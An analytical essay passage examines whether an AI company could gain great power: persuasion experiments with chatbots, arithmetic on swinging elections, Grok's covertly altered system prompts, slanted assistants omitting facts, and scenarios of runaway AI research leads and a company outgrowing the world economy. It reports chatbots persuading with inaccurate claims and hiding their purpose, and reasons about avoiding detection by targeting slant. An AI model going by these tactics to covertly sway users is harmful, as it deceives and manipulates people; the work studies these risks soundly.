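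A platform's owner could also adjust the ranking deliberately. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) did this without X's help, using a browser extension to reorder American users' feeds during the 2024 campaign. The experiment lasted ten days, and 1,256 people completed it. Those who saw less partisan hostility felt about two degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale of 0 to 100, and those who saw more felt about two and a half degrees colder. Afterwards, 74% said they had noticed no impact on their experience of X. Their measured use of the platform did not change significantly either, so an owner might lose little activity by making such a change.

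### Persuasion by chatbot

A chatbot can answer each objection as it comes up. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 19 models argued for assigned positions on 707 issues in conversations with 76,977 British adults. People rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the chats, which lasted nine minutes on average. One version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved average agreement by almost 12 points compared with a control group. Talking to a model moved people 41 to 52% more than reading a short message it had written.

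Voters are harder to move on candidates they already know. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Hause Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump with 2,306 Americans before the 2024 election, and ran similar experiments in Canada and Poland. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on this paper and another, Vargiu and Nai (2025) put the effect in the presidential race at 2 to 3 points on a scale of 0 to 100, and estimate that political advertising moves less than one percentage point of votes. The effect reached double digits in Massachusetts, where the chatbots argued about a ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. A company may care more about an obscure vote on satellite licences than about who becomes president, and people's opinions on the licences are probably easier to change.

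Direct comparisons also favour chatbots over advertising. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people. One question was whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. Chatbots raised the share in favour by 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for a short campaign video. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least, though it was still more persuasive than the video. In the first of the two experiments, no model refused to argue the side it was given.

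Newer models also outperform skilled people at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included fundraisers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and earned bonuses for doing well, but AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a person.

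AI won mainly by making more claims. It wrote 294 words per reply, against 54 for the debaters, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters with extra coaching. People were poor at spotting falsehoods. Whether they thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. David Rand, a senior author on the two 2025 papers, said in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission".

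Most of AI's persuasive effect fades within months. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 follow-up, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, while the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to an undetectable level. People asked by AI to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children gave about 15 pence more than people asked by professional fundraisers. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

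People in the election experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to a *Nature* press release, whereas a company acting in secret would not warn them. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) came closer to this situation, because its chatbots were told to get people to sign real British petitions while hiding that purpose. The chatbots succeeded in getting people to sign, but changes in opinion poorly predicted changes in behaviour. A company that moved someone's opinion by ten points might therefore not gain that person's vote.

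These experiments also suggest that watching people does little to make them easier to persuade. In the 2025 experiments, giving models personal information about each participant added only 0.43 points on average. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones. Personal data may be more useful for choosing whom to approach, such as undecided voters in a close district.

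Frontier developers don't have a monopoly on persuasion either. Hackenburg and colleagues had a small open-weight model write several replies and send the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, enough to match a much larger OpenAI model. A political party could do the same. But if both parties rent their chatbots from one company, that company can still decide which positions its models will argue for.

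### How many votes could a company move?

Suppose a company reaches 40% of voters and moves 2% of them from one candidate to the other. Then 0.8% of all voters switch. Each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so the margin between the candidates moves by twice as much:

change in margin = 2 × share reached × share moved = 2 × 0.40 × 0.02 = 1.6 points

A shift of that size in the decisive states would have changed the winner of the 2000, 2016 and 2020 American presidential elections. It would have fallen just short in 2024, when Trump won Pennsylvania by 1.7 points.

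The 2% is an assumption about how many people switch. It differs from the 2 to 3 points in Lin's experiments, which measured how strongly people leaned towards a candidate. The 2% also describes people who paid attention and had just seen the material. The next table makes the example more realistic. The persuasion experiments support its figure for decay, but its other figures are guesses.

| Step | Assumption | Change in margin |
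|---|---|---|
| Straight after the campaign | 40% reached, 2% of them moved | 1.6 points |
| Decay | 40% of the effect is left a month later, on election day | 0.64 points |
| Inattention | Half of those reached ignore the material | 0.32 points |
| Rival messages | The other side cancels half of what is left | 0.16 points |

A shift of 0.16 points would have changed only the 2000 election. The risk of detection could outweigh even that small gain. If the public has a one-in-four chance of finding out before the vote, and the favoured candidate loses a full point when it does, the expected change is 0.75 × 0.16 − 0.25 × 1, a loss of 0.13 points.

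The company could improve its chances by acting in the last few days. Without decay, the shift would be 0.4 points and the expected gain would be 0.05. It could also repeat the message, since *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)* reports larger shifts when people see similarly biased content several times. Reaching 40% of voters with real conversations would be harder. In the 2026 experiments, participants talked for a median of 14 minutes, and the researchers paid them. A feed can easily reach that many people, but each post has much less effect than a conversation.

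The example also depends on a close race. The company could not stop a candidate ten points ahead from winning. To steer world outcomes, it would have to keep finding close races in many countries, and the winners would then have to do what it wanted. The telegraph and news monopolies of the nineteenth century faced the same limit.

### Grok's political answers in 2025

xAI's changes to Grok give some idea of how likely users are to detect such changes. In February 2025, users found an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation in the reasoning Grok displayed before its answers. An xAI co-founder said an employee had made the change without approval, and the company reversed it.

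On 14 May Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions, including one about baseball. Users noticed within hours because Grok was posting publicly on X. The company said someone had made an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. It began publishing those instructions.

In July, after Musk complained about its answers, Grok received a new instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them. Two days later, Grok was praising Hitler on X. The company deleted posts, removed the instruction and apologised.

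The New York Times put 41 political questions to successive versions of Grok and reported in September that by 11 July answers to more than half had moved to the right, while about a third, mostly on social issues, had moved to the left. In one case Musk called an answer idiotic and promised to fix it, and by the next day Grok was giving a different one. So the owner of a chatbot can change what it tells millions of people overnight, but xAI's control was clumsy, producing some answers it wanted, others it presumably did not, and a scandal.

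We can learn little from these cases about how often such changes go unnoticed, because nobody can count the unnoticed ones. Grok is also unusually easy to check because it answers strangers in public. Most chatbot conversations are private, and people who get different answers to the same question will rarely compare them.

### Could biased advisers hide a company's rise?

80,000 Hours fears that a company could keep people from noticing its growing power. It could do this by leaving out facts, without having to persuade anyone. If most people asked one company's assistant for the news, the assistant could mention the company's new satellites but omit its contracts with the police. Each answer could be accurate, so a fact-checker would find no errors.

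Some evidence suggests that a slant in ordinary answers influences people. Jillian Fisher and colleagues at the University of Washington had 299 Democrats and Republicans discuss political decisions with a chatbot that was liberal, conservative or neutral. People moved towards the chatbot's side even when it opposed their own party, although those who knew more about AI moved less. Daily use of an assistant could also renew its influence before it faded. But none of the experiments described here followed people who used a slanted assistant daily for months, so the size of that effect is unknown.

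Outsiders can detect a slant fairly easily if every user gets it. If other chatbots leave out criticism of the company in 20% of relevant answers and the company's own chatbot leaves it out in 30%, a researcher would need about 290 answers from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A slant is harder to detect if only selected people get it, such as journalists covering the company or voters in one district, because a test from an ordinary account would find nothing wrong. Uber's Greyball also singled out selected people, and it ran for several years before the press exposed it.

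People would still have other sources even if nobody detected a slant in a chatbot's answers. Amazon and Viasat objected to SpaceX's plan for a million satellites because the FCC had published the application, and they would have objected whatever Grok told the public. Rivals, dismissed employees and foreign governments all have reasons to talk about a company that is gaining power, and users who hear about it can ask another chatbot the same question. To hide its growing power for years, the company would have to influence most of these people, or the places where they publish, as well as its own users. It could much more easily hide it for a few months, while a merger or a law goes through.

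## A lead in AI that rivals cannot close

A few months could be enough for a company to gain great power if its AI were improving very quickly. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, argued this in 2026 on her blog, Planned Obsolescence.

### From a short lead to dependence

Cotra notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for about two years, and that their chatbots are fairly interchangeable. She then supposes that AI becomes as good at AI research as the people who do it now. Progress would speed up, starting at the company that got there first. A rival might stay just three months behind, but the leader would now make far more progress in three months, so its AI could become vastly more capable than anyone else's.

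Cotra expects people to need AI to defend against AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. Software developers would need it to fix the flaws that other AI finds, auditors to catch AI-run fraud, and armies to defend against other armies' AI. If one company's AI is far ahead, nobody else's will be good enough for these jobs. People might then have to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude", in Cotra's words, which use Anthropic's model as an example.

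The company could sell its best AI to the police and the army, which would then depend on it. It could also keep that AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threaten even the American military. Cotra thinks there is a good chance that a lead of a few months would grow into a very large gap in ability. She calls the weapons scenario plausible, and says both it and the growing gap depend on how fast AI improves once it does the research.

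### Three months at ten times the pace

The gap in ability can be measured in months of progress at the old pace:

gap in ability = lead in time × new pace ÷ old pace

Suppose the leader automates its research on 1 January, and its progress becomes ten times faster. A rival three months behind reaches the same point on 1 April. By then the leader has made progress that would have taken 3 × 10 = 30 months at the old pace. The rival now speeds up tenfold too, so the gap stays at 30 months of old-pace progress. For comparison, being 30 months behind in December 2026 would mean using AI from June 2024.

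The rival is still only three months behind, so on 1 July it can do whatever the leader could do on 1 April. Each ability therefore stays exclusive to the leader for only three months, although the leader always has newer ones. A government that wanted a substitute for the leader's current AI could buy an equally good system from the rival within three months, but by then it might need protection from something much better.

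The gap between the leader and a rival keeps growing if the pace of progress keeps rising. If the leader's pace doubles every three months and the rival follows the same path three months later, then after the first quarter the gap equals 6 months of progress at the original pace. It grows to 12, 24 and 48 months over the next three quarters.

The leader's advantage stays smaller if rivals speed up early. Suppose the leader starts three months ahead, and its research AI speeds up its progress tenfold in January. It gains ten months of progress that month while its rival gains one, so the gap grows to 12 months. If the leader sells the AI from 1 February and the rival gets the same boost, the gap stops growing.

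### What makes the lead last or shrink

The tenfold pace is an assumption. Whether AI research could speed up that much depends on the research feedback loop, in which better AI does more research, which produces better AI. But each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Suppose the first doubling of AI's research ability takes 12 months. The table shows how long each later doubling takes if AI does all the research and twice the ability gets the work done twice as fast.

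| Research needed for each new doubling | Months per doubling |
|---|---|
| The same as for the last | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 |
| Twice as much as for the last | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| Three times as much as for the last | 12, 18, 27, 40.5 |

Only the case in the first row leads to an intelligence explosion, and even there a physical limit, such as the supply of chips, would eventually stop it. In the last row, progress slows even though AI does all the work.

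William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that research effort will grow fast enough to overcome such difficulties. The world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year. They estimate that the work AI systems can do is growing more than 500 times faster than the work people can do, because developers use more chips, train models more efficiently and get more out of them after training. Once AI does as much research as people, total effort would grow at roughly AI's rate. They expect this to produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. That forecast is for technology in general and doesn't estimate how much faster AI itself would improve.

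The time experiments take may limit how much AI can speed up research. A training run can take weeks, however quickly AI analyses the results. If a fifth of a project's time is spent on waiting that AI can't shorten, the project can't go more than five times faster, even if everything else is instant. A tenfold speed-up requires that share to be a tenth or less. OpenAI warned in September 2026 that the supply of computing power may increasingly determine how fast its experiments run, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. Limited computing power would slow every developer, but it would slow those with the most chips least.

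The leader can also keep its best model inside the company, so that rivals can't use it for their own research. It then loses revenue it needs for chips and staff, and customers may go to a competitor that sells a slightly worse model. A company with another large source of income, such as SpaceX with Starlink, could afford to hold a model back for longer.

Keeping a model inside the company also makes it harder to copy. Distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one, requires access to the better model. American companies have complained that Chinese ones distill their models, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model close to the best American ones. Within a week the White House had stepped up its accusations of illicit distillation and hinted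 at bans and sanctions, as @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* reports. Nvidia's chief executive then published a letter against restricting open models, and by the end of the week 235 companies had signed it, including OpenAI and Google, although they have the most to lose from copying.

Anyone who stole the leading model's parameters could catch up in one step if they had enough chips to run it. Kimi K3's parameters take up about 1.5 terabytes, and one recommended set-up needs 64 or more AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. But if the leader were improving at ten times the earlier pace, the stolen model would fall as far behind in one month as it previously would have in ten. To keep up, the thief would have to keep stealing newer models or use the stolen one to speed up its own research.

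Employees who change jobs take ideas with them. California, where all three companies Cotra names are based, does not enforce most agreements that would stop employees from joining a competitor. Automation could reduce these leaks, because if AI did most of the research, fewer people would understand the methods well enough to take them elsewhere.

### How close the developers are

Public rankings show no company with a long lead. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 narrowly led models from Anthropic and Google on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked*. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and cost about 40% as much per task. On 3 December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score.

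Google shows how quickly a leader can fall behind. Hindustan Times reports that by July a model from the Chinese company Z.ai was better at tasks such as creating software than anything Google was selling. Google is the only one of the three companies that owns large communications networks.

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so the gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones is a rough guide to how long a lead lasts. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* describes how the engineer Sebastian Raschka measures this gap by counting the days since a closed model on public sale first matched an open model's score. By this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, was 64 days behind at release and 93 days behind on 3 December. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind at release.

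The gap looks wider in other tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several of that research group's estimates, and the UK government's AI Security Institute made its own in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

| What the test measured | How far open models were behind | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, December 2026 | 3 months | HeadTopics |
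| General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Length of task a model can finish, September 2026 | 4.4 months | Tom's Hardware |
| Cyber operations, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Cyber operations, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

Public tests may understate how far behind open models are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, puts them 4 to 6 months behind on tests with published questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. One possible reason is that developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen.

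All these comparisons also leave out unreleased models. METR learned of three unreleased Anthropic models, which finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Rivals were further behind those models than any public ranking shows. It is unknown how far ahead the other companies' unreleased models are.

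### Has research already sped up?

In May 2026, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was still too early to tell whether AI progress had begun to accelerate. Anthropic's Mythos model looked like a jump, but it was a single model and might have owed its performance to an unusually large increase in computing power.

METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR as saying it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, the speed-up was 1.9 times, with an error range of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports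 that METR guessed about 80% of the speed-up came from using AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

The index may exaggerate the change, because it covers tasks that are easy to check and because progress may have been unusually slow in the years used for comparison. Outsiders also can't examine most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted the majority of what METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing the redacted material could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, so the company evidently believes it knows things its competitors don't.

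In informal polls, Anthropic employees using its best internal model reported a much larger effect, saying they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, and even an accurate answer of 12 could be consistent with a doubling overall. If AI makes half the steps in a project 12 times faster and doesn't speed up the rest, the project takes 1/2 + 1/24 of its former time, so it goes about 1.8 times as fast.

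Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from this that each Anthropic researcher had become more than twice as productive, if the code was as good as before. Some of his colleagues disagree.

If research moves twice as fast, a three-month lead equals six months of progress at the old pace. Cotra's argument depends on a much larger speedup, which would probably require AI to do most of the research without people.

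OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, the share of research tasks its agents completed alone rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Part of the increase may reflect changes in which tasks researchers delegated, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes.

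The agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but in only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing the software that runs finished models. They are also poor at judging which experiments are worth doing, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, and their finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's staff. If a team expects to do the same work with the remaining 60%, it values the agents at about two-thirds more output per person, far less than 12 times.

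People still supply most of the ideas. OpenAI's researchers credited people with every central idea they identified in the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September. Some said they had developed ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said his main idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Infobae reports that another had "no confidence" that people would stay ahead at producing ideas for long.

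AI research might be fully automated soon. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation from Anthropic's data in which AI leads the company's research by mid-2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of that year. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028. METR saw no obstacle that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about possible obstacles several times and has little confidence in this conclusion.

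### Which abilities would matter against a state

A company whose AI was better at writing essays or software would get rich before it became dangerous to governments. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) lists cyber operations, weapons design and strategic planning among the abilities that could help a small group seize power. A company that alone had these abilities would not need any government to adopt its AI before trying to seize power. Forethought means AI that surpasses the best human experts in these fields, which it considered far beyond the systems of 2025.

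Cyber operations need the fewest physical resources. A company whose AI could find flaws that nobody else could find might break into government systems or shut them down without needing a factory. Open-weight models are also further behind in this field than in general ability. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, tested the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 and found it significantly less capable at cyber operations than the strongest closed American models. But disabling a state's computers, like cutting off its satellite service, would block the state's actions without letting the company direct them.

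Weapons take longer because, although AI might produce a design in days, somebody has to test it, obtain the materials and build it in quantity. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect research to speed up most in fields such as mathematics and computer science, and least where experiments are slow or expensive. A company building weapons would also need sites and suppliers, which its home state could notice.

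Better strategic planning might help a company choose which officials to approach, which laws to exploit and when to make an offer, but the value of planning depends on the resources the company already has. A chess program can beat any human player from an equal start, but a grandmaster would easily beat it if it started without its queen and both rooks. A company without soldiers or territory starts at a similar disadvantage against a large state, however well it plans.

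Faster AI progress could help the leading company somewhat, because governments would still need time to hold hearings, argue and pass laws. If AI progressed ten times as fast as before, a law that took two years to pass would arrive after what used to be 20 years of progress.

### Does past parity count against a runaway lead?

The record so far gives good reason to doubt Cotra's scenario. Several companies have stayed near the front for years, despite large differences in money and staff. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled after October 2025, yet OpenAI tied with it the following September, so OpenAI must have either sped up too or started ahead. The tie also suggests that the lead at the crucial moment could be very short. If a company with a two-week lead worked at ten times the normal pace for those two weeks, it would gain only about five months of progress at the normal pace.

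Followers have also improved quickly. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser and an advocate for open models, calculated in September that the length of tasks open models can complete was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. The trends may not continue, because a developer that learns by copying will find it harder to overtake than to catch up.

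A monopoly might matter most in cyber operations, but governments already doubt that they can keep dangerous cyber abilities in a few hands. In June 2026, the cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand jointly warned about AI-assisted attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes the warning to mean that the agencies no longer think they can limit such abilities to well-meaning users. The spread of these abilities also gives more states the tools to defend themselves without the leader's help.

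Cotra's supporters can reply that all this evidence comes from a period when people did most of the research, while her argument is about what happens after that. A steady lag in months doesn't refute her argument, because it allows the lag to stay the same. If open models are still three months behind after the leader's pace doubles, the gap in ability has doubled. A better test would measure that gap directly, on a scale where equal steps represent equal amounts of progress.

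Followers have stayed close to the leading AI developers by using the leaders' models, distilling them and hiring people who know how the leaders work. If a leader stopped releasing its best models and replaced many of its researchers with AI, followers would lose much of this help just as the leader sped up.

This reply shows only that parity could end. To gain a lead that rivals cannot close, a company would still need a strong feedback loop, a head start of more than a few weeks when research is automated, and the ability to keep its methods secret. If the pace rose gradually rather than suddenly, rivals and governments would also have more warning, even if the eventual gap were the same.

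Outsiders probably would not see that warning. METR has examined one company in this depth and could publish only part of what it found. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the research abilities of public models are becoming harder to measure. A gap between two companies' unreleased models could grow for months before it appeared in any public ranking.

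## Growing richer than the rest of the world

A company with much better AI than anyone else could use it to build robots and factories until it owned most of the world economy, without attacking anyone. Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) examines this possibility mainly for countries, and at the end for a single company. He calls the work speculative and says he holds its conclusions lightly.

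### Growth that speeds up with size

In recent history, countries' economies have grown roughly exponentially, by a fairly steady percentage each year. If two economies produce 60 and 40 units and both grow by 3% a year, they will produce about 146 and 97 after 30 years. Both will be much richer, but the larger one will still produce 60% of the total.

Today a country can build more machines but can't manufacture people to run them. Davidson thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do people's mental work and, through robots, their physical work, would remove this limit on growth. A country could then turn its output into more workers, who would produce more output. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that growth would keep accelerating because a larger AI workforce could also improve technology. Twice as many factories make twice as many goods, and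 if the workforce also finds better methods, output more than doubles.

Davidson's equation for this kind of growth is:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is an economy's output at the start, t is the time in years, and k sets how strongly size affects growth. The growth rate at any moment equals k times current output. If k is 0.0005, an economy with a starting output of 60 initially grows at 3% a year, and one with a starting output of 40 at 2%.

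| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 86 | 50 | 63% |
| 20 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 30 | 600 | 100 | 86% |

By year 30 the larger economy is growing at 30% a year and the smaller one at 5%. The smaller economy is on the same path, about 17 years behind. As with a lead in AI research, a fixed delay produces a growing gap when progress speeds up. In Davidson's own example, a leader is 14 years ahead and output eventually doubles every two years. The leader is then seven doublings ahead, so its economy is 128 times as large.

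The equation can't hold for long, because the larger economy's output would become infinite after about 33 years. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that such growth usually slows long before that point and follows an S-shaped curve. In the example, if growth slowed after 20 years, the larger economy would have 69% of the total, and the smaller one might later catch up. Davidson thinks a leader could make its advantage permanent by being first to claim energy and materials in space, since less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth. SpaceX's million satellites would be a tiny step toward this.

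### Trade, suppliers and copying

Davidson's first objection to his own argument is that the other countries can trade with each other. Suppose the leader produces 40 and three other countries produce 20 each. If all four grow separately under the same equation, after 30 years the leader produces 100 and the others about 29 each, so the leader's share rises from 40% to 54%. But if the three trade freely with each other, they grow like one economy that starts at 60 and reaches 600, and the leader's share falls to 14%.

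A leader therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else. The United States has about a quarter. Davidson points out that Britain's share rose from 1% to 8% between 1500 and 1900, and that a similar eightfold rise in American output relative to everyone else's would give the United States about 72%. The precedent is weak because Britain took four centuries and ended far below half. Together, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia already produce just over half. A company would start with a much smaller share, since no company earns even 1% of world output.

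Another difficulty is that no country makes everything it needs. If the United States suddenly stopped trading, it would have to reinvent ASML's machines before it could make more advanced chips. Davidson imagines that such a break cuts output everywhere to a third of its previous level. A country that had more than half of world output beforehand would still have more than half, and it could limit the loss by reducing trade gradually. He doesn't think this objection defeats the argument that a country could outgrow the rest of the world. It is more serious for a company, which would need other people's mines, power stations, machine tools and chips. In a later online discussion, Davidson said that ASML might refuse a poor offer from the leading AI company, wait six months and deal with a rival instead.

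Davidson considers technological diffusion the strongest objection. A leader has to invent each new technique, while followers can copy it, which helped Japan and China grow faster than the United States for decades. If every new technique spread at once, the economies of size 60 and 40 would grow at the same rate and keep their shares. A government could try to stop the spread, but it would have to block many profitable sales by its own companies, and it probably couldn't prevent foreigners from buying a robot and taking it apart to copy it.

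Selling AI services would also spread production to other countries. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so an American AI company could earn a lot by telling German workers how to build better robots with the machines they already have. The new robots would be in Germany, where they could build more robots and the government could tax their output. If several AI companies competed for the work, the German manufacturers might keep most of the gains. A monopolist could charge far more and might eventually buy the factories.

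Davidson expects diffusion to be a smaller problem for a company than for a country, because a company can refuse sales that would help its competitors, while a country's firms compete with one another to make such sales. But a company that refuses too many sales will struggle to pay for its own factories. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) discusses the work of the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that past technological revolutions favoured the great powers that spread a technology widely through their economies, whether or not they invented it. A company would have to achieve something similar using only factories it owned or could hire.

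### One company against $400 trillion

In Davidson's scenario, a company first gets a monopoly on frontier AI, perhaps by automating AI research before its rivals do. Since AI would eventually do far more thinking than people, the company would control nearly all the world's mental labour. That would not be enough to produce half of the world's output, because much of it also requires physical work. AI might design a bridge in seconds, for example, but someone would still have to make the steel and pour the concrete.

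The company would therefore need more than half of the world's physical capital, such as factories, machines and buildings, before a rival developed equally good AI. Davidson puts the total at about $400 trillion, or four times the world's annual output. He notes that even spending $1 trillion a year, more than the US government spends on physical capital, would not buy enough. Buying half the total at that rate would take 200 years.

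The alternative is to build machines that build more machines. Davidson supposes that the company has acquired $1 trillion of capital and has nine months left before its monopoly ends. If the capital doubles every month, the company ends up with:

$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion

This is only slightly more than the $400 trillion that everyone else holds. Davidson assumed world output of about $100 trillion. With the $123.6 trillion projected for 2026, the same method gives about $494 trillion of capital.

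Davidson himself estimated that, just after AGI arrives, physical capital would take about a year to double. At that rate, the company would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months. It would need more than eight years to reach $400 trillion, and about nine to overtake everyone else if their capital grew by 3% a year.

He later decided he had chosen the wrong starting point. AI might keep improving very quickly through better software alone, until those gains ran out and rivals caught up. That would give the company until then to overtake everyone else, with better AI and more time for experiments with robots than he had first assumed. In the online discussion, he suggested the most plausible version involved a lead of about six months, $250 billion of capital and monthly doublings that kept getting faster. He still expected the company to fail.

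The acceleration matters a great deal in this version. If the company started with $250 billion and its capital doubled every month without speeding up, it would have $16 trillion after six months, or 4% of what everyone else had. Another participant calculated that, in the original example, the company would still complete nine doublings in about nine months if the first took about 2.4 months and the pace doubled with every three doublings.

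### How fast could factories copy themselves?

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, estimated the doubling time in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He used US government tables that record what 402 industries buy from one another, such as the steel that machine-tool makers buy. He calculated that a fully automated economy could reproduce itself in about a year if it reinvested everything it made, which matches the estimate that Davidson and Rose Hadshar give in *The industrial explosion*.

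*The AI Industrial Explosion* presents the calculation in more detail and adds obstacles, including construction delays and more expensive mining and energy. Its doubling times range from nine months, if every plant runs continuously, to 2.2 years, if plants stop for maintenance and people consume part of the output. The table applies these doubling times to Davidson's company, which starts with $1 trillion.

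| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Capital after nine months | Time to reach $400 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | Davidson's example | $512 trillion | 8.6 months |
| 9 months | *The AI Industrial Explosion*, plants never stop | $2 trillion | 6.5 years |
| 1 year | Davidson's estimate for just after AGI | $1.7 trillion | 8.6 years |
| 2.2 years | *The AI Industrial Explosion*, with maintenance and consumption | $1.3 trillion | 19 years |

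A single robot could pay for itself much faster than this. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock, replacing a worker who earns $30 an hour, would cover its cost in six weeks. But the robot also needs a factory to work in and a power station to supply it, and those take longer to build and pay for themselves.

The start would probably be slower still, because today's economy makes few robots and few of the machine tools needed to build them. Binder thinks total production would take several years to double for the first time, and electricity generation about four years. A company could spend all its money on the most useful machines, but it would be competing with everyone else for them.

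Binder considers his estimate of one year conservative because it assumes 2017 production methods and no new technology apart from automation. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a biological reason to think that much faster growth is possible, which is that fruit flies can double their total mass in less than a week in ideal conditions. But fruit flies eat food that plants have already made, while an automated economy would have to mine and refine its own materials. Nobody has built an industrial system that copies itself every month, and the company would have to invent one during its brief monopoly.

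Even a slower pace could matter greatly between states. Binder points out that if output doubles every year, a two-year head start gives a country four times the production of a rival that started out equal. The same head start would help Davidson's company much less, because its $1 trillion would grow to $4 trillion, only 1% of what everyone else had.

### Could rivals copy fast enough?

Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, a forecast in which AI takes over AI research, is more confident that a leader could outgrow the world. In the discussion with Davidson, he argued that people copy technology at human speed. If the leader's technology improves 100 times faster than normal, a foreign company that spends a year copying one of its robots will end up a century behind, measured at the normal rate of progress.

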